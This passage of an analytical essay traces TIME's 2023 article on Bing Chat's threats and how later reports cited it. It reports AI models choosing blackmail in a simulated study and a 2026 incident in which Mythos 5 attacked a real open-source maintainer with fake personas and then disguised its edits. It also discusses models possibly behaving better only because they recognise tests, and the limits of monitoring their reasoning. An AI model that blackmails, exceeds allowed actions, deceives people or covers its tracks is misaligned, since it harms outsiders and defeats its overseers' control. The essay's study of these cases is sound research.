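One result complicates the idea that the models were merely playing along. When Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, it chose blackmail 55 per cent of the time, against 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was being tested. If it had blackmailed people only because it recognised a piece of fiction, the difference should have gone the other way. (It may also have recognised some tests as tests of its ethics, and behaved accordingly.)

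The study gives little support to the mask picture, because the prompts were ordinary office emails with no jailbreak and the models reasoned about leverage in plain English. The results fit story-acting better, since the emails supplied a plot. But the story included a goal and a plan for protecting it, which makes the models' behavior much closer to the kind of failure Hilton feared than anything Bing Chat did.

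### The July 2026 incident

A year later, a model targeted real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks. Each model had to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

In 10 of the runs, a model took actions on the live internet that the test did not allow. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its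 earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's set-up was partly to blame. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had the correct instructions.

In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. This might suggest that it was acting out a story, but with real victims. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated internet access. They inserted up to 16 statements into the summary the model used to remember its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the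 test.

After about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked directly that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. Yet it attacked in all 25 replays that contained all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25.

The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files, and sometimes it cited the date, 2026, though that was the actual date. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, whether or not they were true. This is a hypothesis, because they had no access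 to the details of the training.

The incident fits neither picture well. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought it was in a story, it should have stopped once it could say that the maintainer was real. The mask picture fits somewhat better, because the model answered direct questions well and then acted against its answers. But no strange prompt triggered the attack, and the model's excuses were ones a person might give. It seems to have pursued the goal AISI gave it with too little regard for anyone in the way. That would meet Hilton's requirement that a system aim at something, although there is no sign that it sought power for its own sake.

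Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its output usually described its surroundings as fake. More capable models did not always do this more often. Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

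That appears to support those who thought such behaviour could be fixed. However, the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test. Karnofsky had warned about a similar kind of false reassurance in 2023.

### Whether Sydney was a warning shot

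Leahy told Perrigo that later systems would become more capable of "manipulating humans and making plans". A little over three years later, Mythos 5 tried to do both against a real person. Leahy's forecast of the behaviour was good. The incident is weaker evidence for his theory of the cause, since investigators found a model too intent on its task rather than an alien mind behind a mask. It also doesn't settle his larger claim that such systems will threaten humanity's survival.

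Gwern Branwen thinks "warning shot" is a poor term for events like Sydney. By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who isn't already worried can dismiss it as a minor, patched bug. On this view, people who call Sydney a warning shot are expressing a conclusion they have reached about AI, and the event alone need not convince anyone else. He is right that Sydney could not settle the argument. A small failure can still be informative if it has the same cause as a larger one, but the causes here seem to differ. Bing Chat had probably received too little of the training that makes a chatbot polite, while Mythos 5's training may have rewarded it too much for finishing the job.

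In both cases, the developers had not intended the behaviour, and outsiders had to work out afterwards why it happened.

### How well developers understand their models

Researchers have learned a good deal about language models since Perrigo complained of how little their makers knew, as the work on persona vectors shows, but they still do not fully understand them. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to break a model down into understandable parts and explain how they combine to produce its behaviour. A complete account of this kind has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and others, describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

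Anthropic's researchers now have tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and the company uses such tools to monitor its models. Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Developers may soon need ways to study models that don't depend on written reasoning. Much of what investigators know about Mythos 5 comes from reading what it wrote while reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing anything down. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Leahy had told Perrigo that models would become harder to understand as they grew more powerful, and the companies' own evidence mostly supports him.

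## How the article was received and cited

### Coverage in the same week

Journalists had been writing about Bing Chat's behaviour for several days before TIME published Perrigo's article, and they differed over how seriously to take it. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023), published in *Fortune* on 14 February, described a chatbot that claimed to feel sad and scared and seemed confused about the year. At Futurism, Tangermann quoted a joke by the investor Marc Andreessen about people asking each other where they were "when Sydney issued her first death threat". The education company DeepLearning.AI presented its roundup, *Bing Unbound*, as a collection of "wacky behavior", but concluded that the most advanced text generators were still "alarmingly unpredictable".

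Tangermann called the threats an early warning sign about Microsoft's product. He compared Bing Chat to earlier chatbots that had embarrassed their makers, such as Tay, which Microsoft shut down in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. Perrigo, by contrast, warned about the whole industry and about systems that did not exist yet.

Kevin Roose's column in the *New York Times*, published the day before Perrigo's article, was serious and much more personal, since Roose was describing his own experience and Perrigo was interpreting other people's. Roose wrote that his two-hour conversation with the chatbot had unsettled him so deeply that he had trouble sleeping. He drew a lesson fairly close to Perrigo's, that such systems might learn to influence people and persuade some of them to do harm.

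The Associated Press published its own report on the same day as TIME. In its headline, the AP asked whether Bing was "too belligerent" and described Microsoft as trying to tame it, which made the hostility sound like a fault the company could correct. The AP reporter, Matt O'Brien, was among the people Bing had insulted. According to GBH, the chatbot's hostility astonished him even though he knew it could not think or feel.

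A day later, the news agency AFP reported that experts thought the angry chatbot was just mimicking humans. Perrigo's article had quoted nobody with that view, and Leahy had told him nearly the opposite, that the threats exposed something alien.

Like Perrigo's article, The American Spectator's *Bing's New AI Assistant Went Rogue* connected Bing Chat with AI safety research. It claimed that only 400 people worldwide were working on AI safety, and expressed hope that the episode would become a "Sputnik moment" that brought in many more. It granted that the episode might not show AI taking over the world, which is a more careful claim than the line under TIME's headline.

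### Responses to the article itself

Far more people wrote about Bing Chat than about Perrigo's article, and responses to the chatbot are easy to mistake for responses to the article. Hubinger's forum post and Lazar's tweets about the threats were already online when the article came out. Karnofsky and Hilton were also assessing the chatbot, and Hilton, writing for 80,000 Hours, illustrated Lazar's case with one of Lazar's own posts.

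The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned the article in the roundup *AI #1*. He wrote that von Hagen's exchange "could be said to have started it all" and that TIME had published an article about Sydney focused on von Hagen. That description fits the article's opening but leaves out Leahy, who supplies most of the argument.

*Bing's threats are a warning shot*, an online essay addressed to "leaders in strategy", relied on the article much more heavily. Its title repeats Leahy's phrase, and it credits TIME for both the threat against Lazar and Leahy's remark that "These things are alien". It leaves out what Leahy went on to say, that good and evil do not really make sense as descriptions of an alien. It then lists seeking power and deceiving people among the things that language models do.

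The essay also adapts Leahy's mask metaphor. Its writer had heard suspicions that Microsoft fine-tuned Bing Chat on sample dialogues without RLHF, and so wrote that the "supervised fine-tuning mask" had slipped.

The writer also argued that it does not matter whether Bing "means" its threats, because the problem is a powerful system that nobody knows how to control. Karnofsky made a similar argument. But the writer went too far in claiming that Microsoft "had no idea how it would respond". Microsoft had tested the chatbot and written rules for it, and most of its answers were presumably the dull ones the company wanted.

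### The incident database and Wikipedia

The AI Incident Database has a copy of Perrigo's article under a shorter headline, *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023). The database collects published reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI and groups them by event. Its editors filed the article as report 2855, one of seven reports under incident 503, which they named "Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users".

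The copy omits the line under TIME's headline, so the prediction of worse to come comes only from Leahy, von Hagen and the unnamed experts, and readers are less likely to take it as a fact that TIME had established. The copy also omits the link to Perrigo's investigation of Kenyan data workers, which leaves his complaint about exploitative labour without visible support. The incident's name is more cautious than either headline because "reportedly" shows that the editors were recording a report they had not confirmed.

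Wikipedia's article on Sydney cites Perrigo five times, including for von Hagen's exchange, the threat against Lazar and Leahy's opinion. The editors also cite the original tweets for von Hagen and Lazar, so readers can check Perrigo's account against what the two users posted, but they cite only TIME for Leahy's opinion.

They quote Leahy's statement that Bing "is the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous", but omit the first half of the sentence, in which he said it was no reason to head for a bunker immediately. They also put the quotation directly after saying that the incident led to new calls for regulating AI. Leahy may well have wanted regulation, but Perrigo's article never mentions it.

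### Von Hagen's messages in a Google DeepMind report

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report by Google DeepMind researchers, includes Bing Chat in a list of real failures by AI assistants. It cites Perrigo when it introduces von Hagen, then quotes Bing Chat as telling von Hagen that he was "a threat to my security and privacy" and that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

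Neither quotation is in TIME's article. Both come from the other exchange that von Hagen posted, which Tangermann had described at Futurism. The DeepMind researchers call von Hagen an engineering student, as Tangermann did, while Perrigo calls him only a student from Germany. The researchers had probably read Futurism's report, or one like it, but they cited only Perrigo.

The quotations are real, so the incomplete citation is a minor problem. The larger problem is that the researchers left out von Hagen's question about whose survival mattered more. Without it, the chatbot's remark about survival looks like part of an answer to a general question about him.

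The omission affects one of the researchers' conclusions. They compare the failures on their list with ChaosGPT, a program that an anonymous user had given the goal of destroying humanity. They write that ChaosGPT's behaviour came from its user, while the earlier failures arose "primarily from effects within the system". This is doubtful for von Hagen's exchange, because his question had set up the conflict.

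The researchers treat Roose's case more carefully, noting that the chatbot declared its love after he had prompted it to act as its "shadow" self. They also warn that all these reports describe specific cases and that not every AI assistant will behave this way.

### The threat against Lazar in later reports

People have cited Bing Chat's blackmail threat against Lazar for longer than anything it wrote to von Hagen. TIME named Lazar, quoted the message, and reported that it had disappeared and that the evidence was a screen recording.

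Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside discuss Bing Chat twice in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They cite Perrigo's article, under the shorter headline also used in the incident database, in a passage on how competition between companies undercuts safety. They write that the chatbot was shown to have threatened users "only weeks" after its launch. In fact, von Hagen received his message after one week, and Perrigo's article appeared after ten days.

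They quote from Lazar's exchange later, in their section on rogue AIs, without citing a source. They describe Lazar as a philosophy professor without naming him, and write that Bing threatened him when he "told the chatbot that he disagreed with it". Perrigo's article doesn't mention a disagreement. The detail may have come from Lazar's recording.

The added detail matters because a chatbot that threatens blackmail over a simple disagreement seems more dangerous than one that a user has deliberately provoked. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out that the message disappeared, a sign that Microsoft had at least some control over what stayed on the screen.

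The paper defines rogue AIs as systems that pursue goals against human interests, and it uses Bing Chat as an example of how hard AI systems are to control. The threats are reasonable evidence of that difficulty, but much weaker evidence that Bing Chat was itself a rogue AI by this definition. The paper does not quite claim that it was, though the placement of the example encourages readers to think so.

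The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks by a large international group of experts, includes the same threat, apparently taken from Hendrycks and colleagues. The report omits most of the identifying details. It describes Bing Chat as "an early version of one leading general-purpose AI chatbot" and Lazar as "one user" who "reported receiving the message".

Some of this is an improvement, such as the removal of the unsupported detail about a disagreement. But "reported receiving" makes the evidence sound weaker than it is, because Lazar had posted a recording. The experts also write that the chatbot produced threats "occasionally", although nobody outside Microsoft had good figures on how often it did. And because they name neither the product nor the year, readers cannot easily tell that the example was three years old and that Microsoft had restricted the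 chatbot within days.

The experts interpret the chatbot's behaviour more carefully than TIME or Hendrycks and colleagues do. They call the chatbot misaligned "in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended", a definition that does not require it to have had goals. They write that it is "unclear whether such instances foreshadow more harmful behaviours" that could contribute to a loss of human control over AI.

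The report came out in February 2026, five months before the Mythos 5 incident. That incident is stronger evidence of dangerous behaviour than any message from Bing Chat.

### The reach of Roose's column

In July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, cited Roose's conversation with Sydney in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, as part of his case for stronger regulation of AI. Perrigo's article is not known to have had any influence on the testimony.

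Researchers were also still citing Roose more than three years after his column was published. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites the column, and *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about detecting manipulation in conversations with AI, cites the full transcript. Willison included the column in a timeline of the Bing episode that he published in November 2024. These examples are too few to show how often people cite either journalist.

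The story also shows up in later language models. In August 2024, a Twitter user showed that Llama 3.1 405B Base could imitate Sydney and produce a rant about Roose. Roose then wrote another column, about his attempts to improve his reputation with chatbots. He said some of them seemed to regard him as a threat.

The column probably spread so widely in part because Roose and the *Times* published the entire conversation. Researchers can read what he typed before each strange reply and judge how much he steered the chatbot. In its two main cases, Perrigo's article leaves out most of von Hagen's question and everything Lazar typed, so a researcher who wants to study the threats closely has to go back to what the two men posted.
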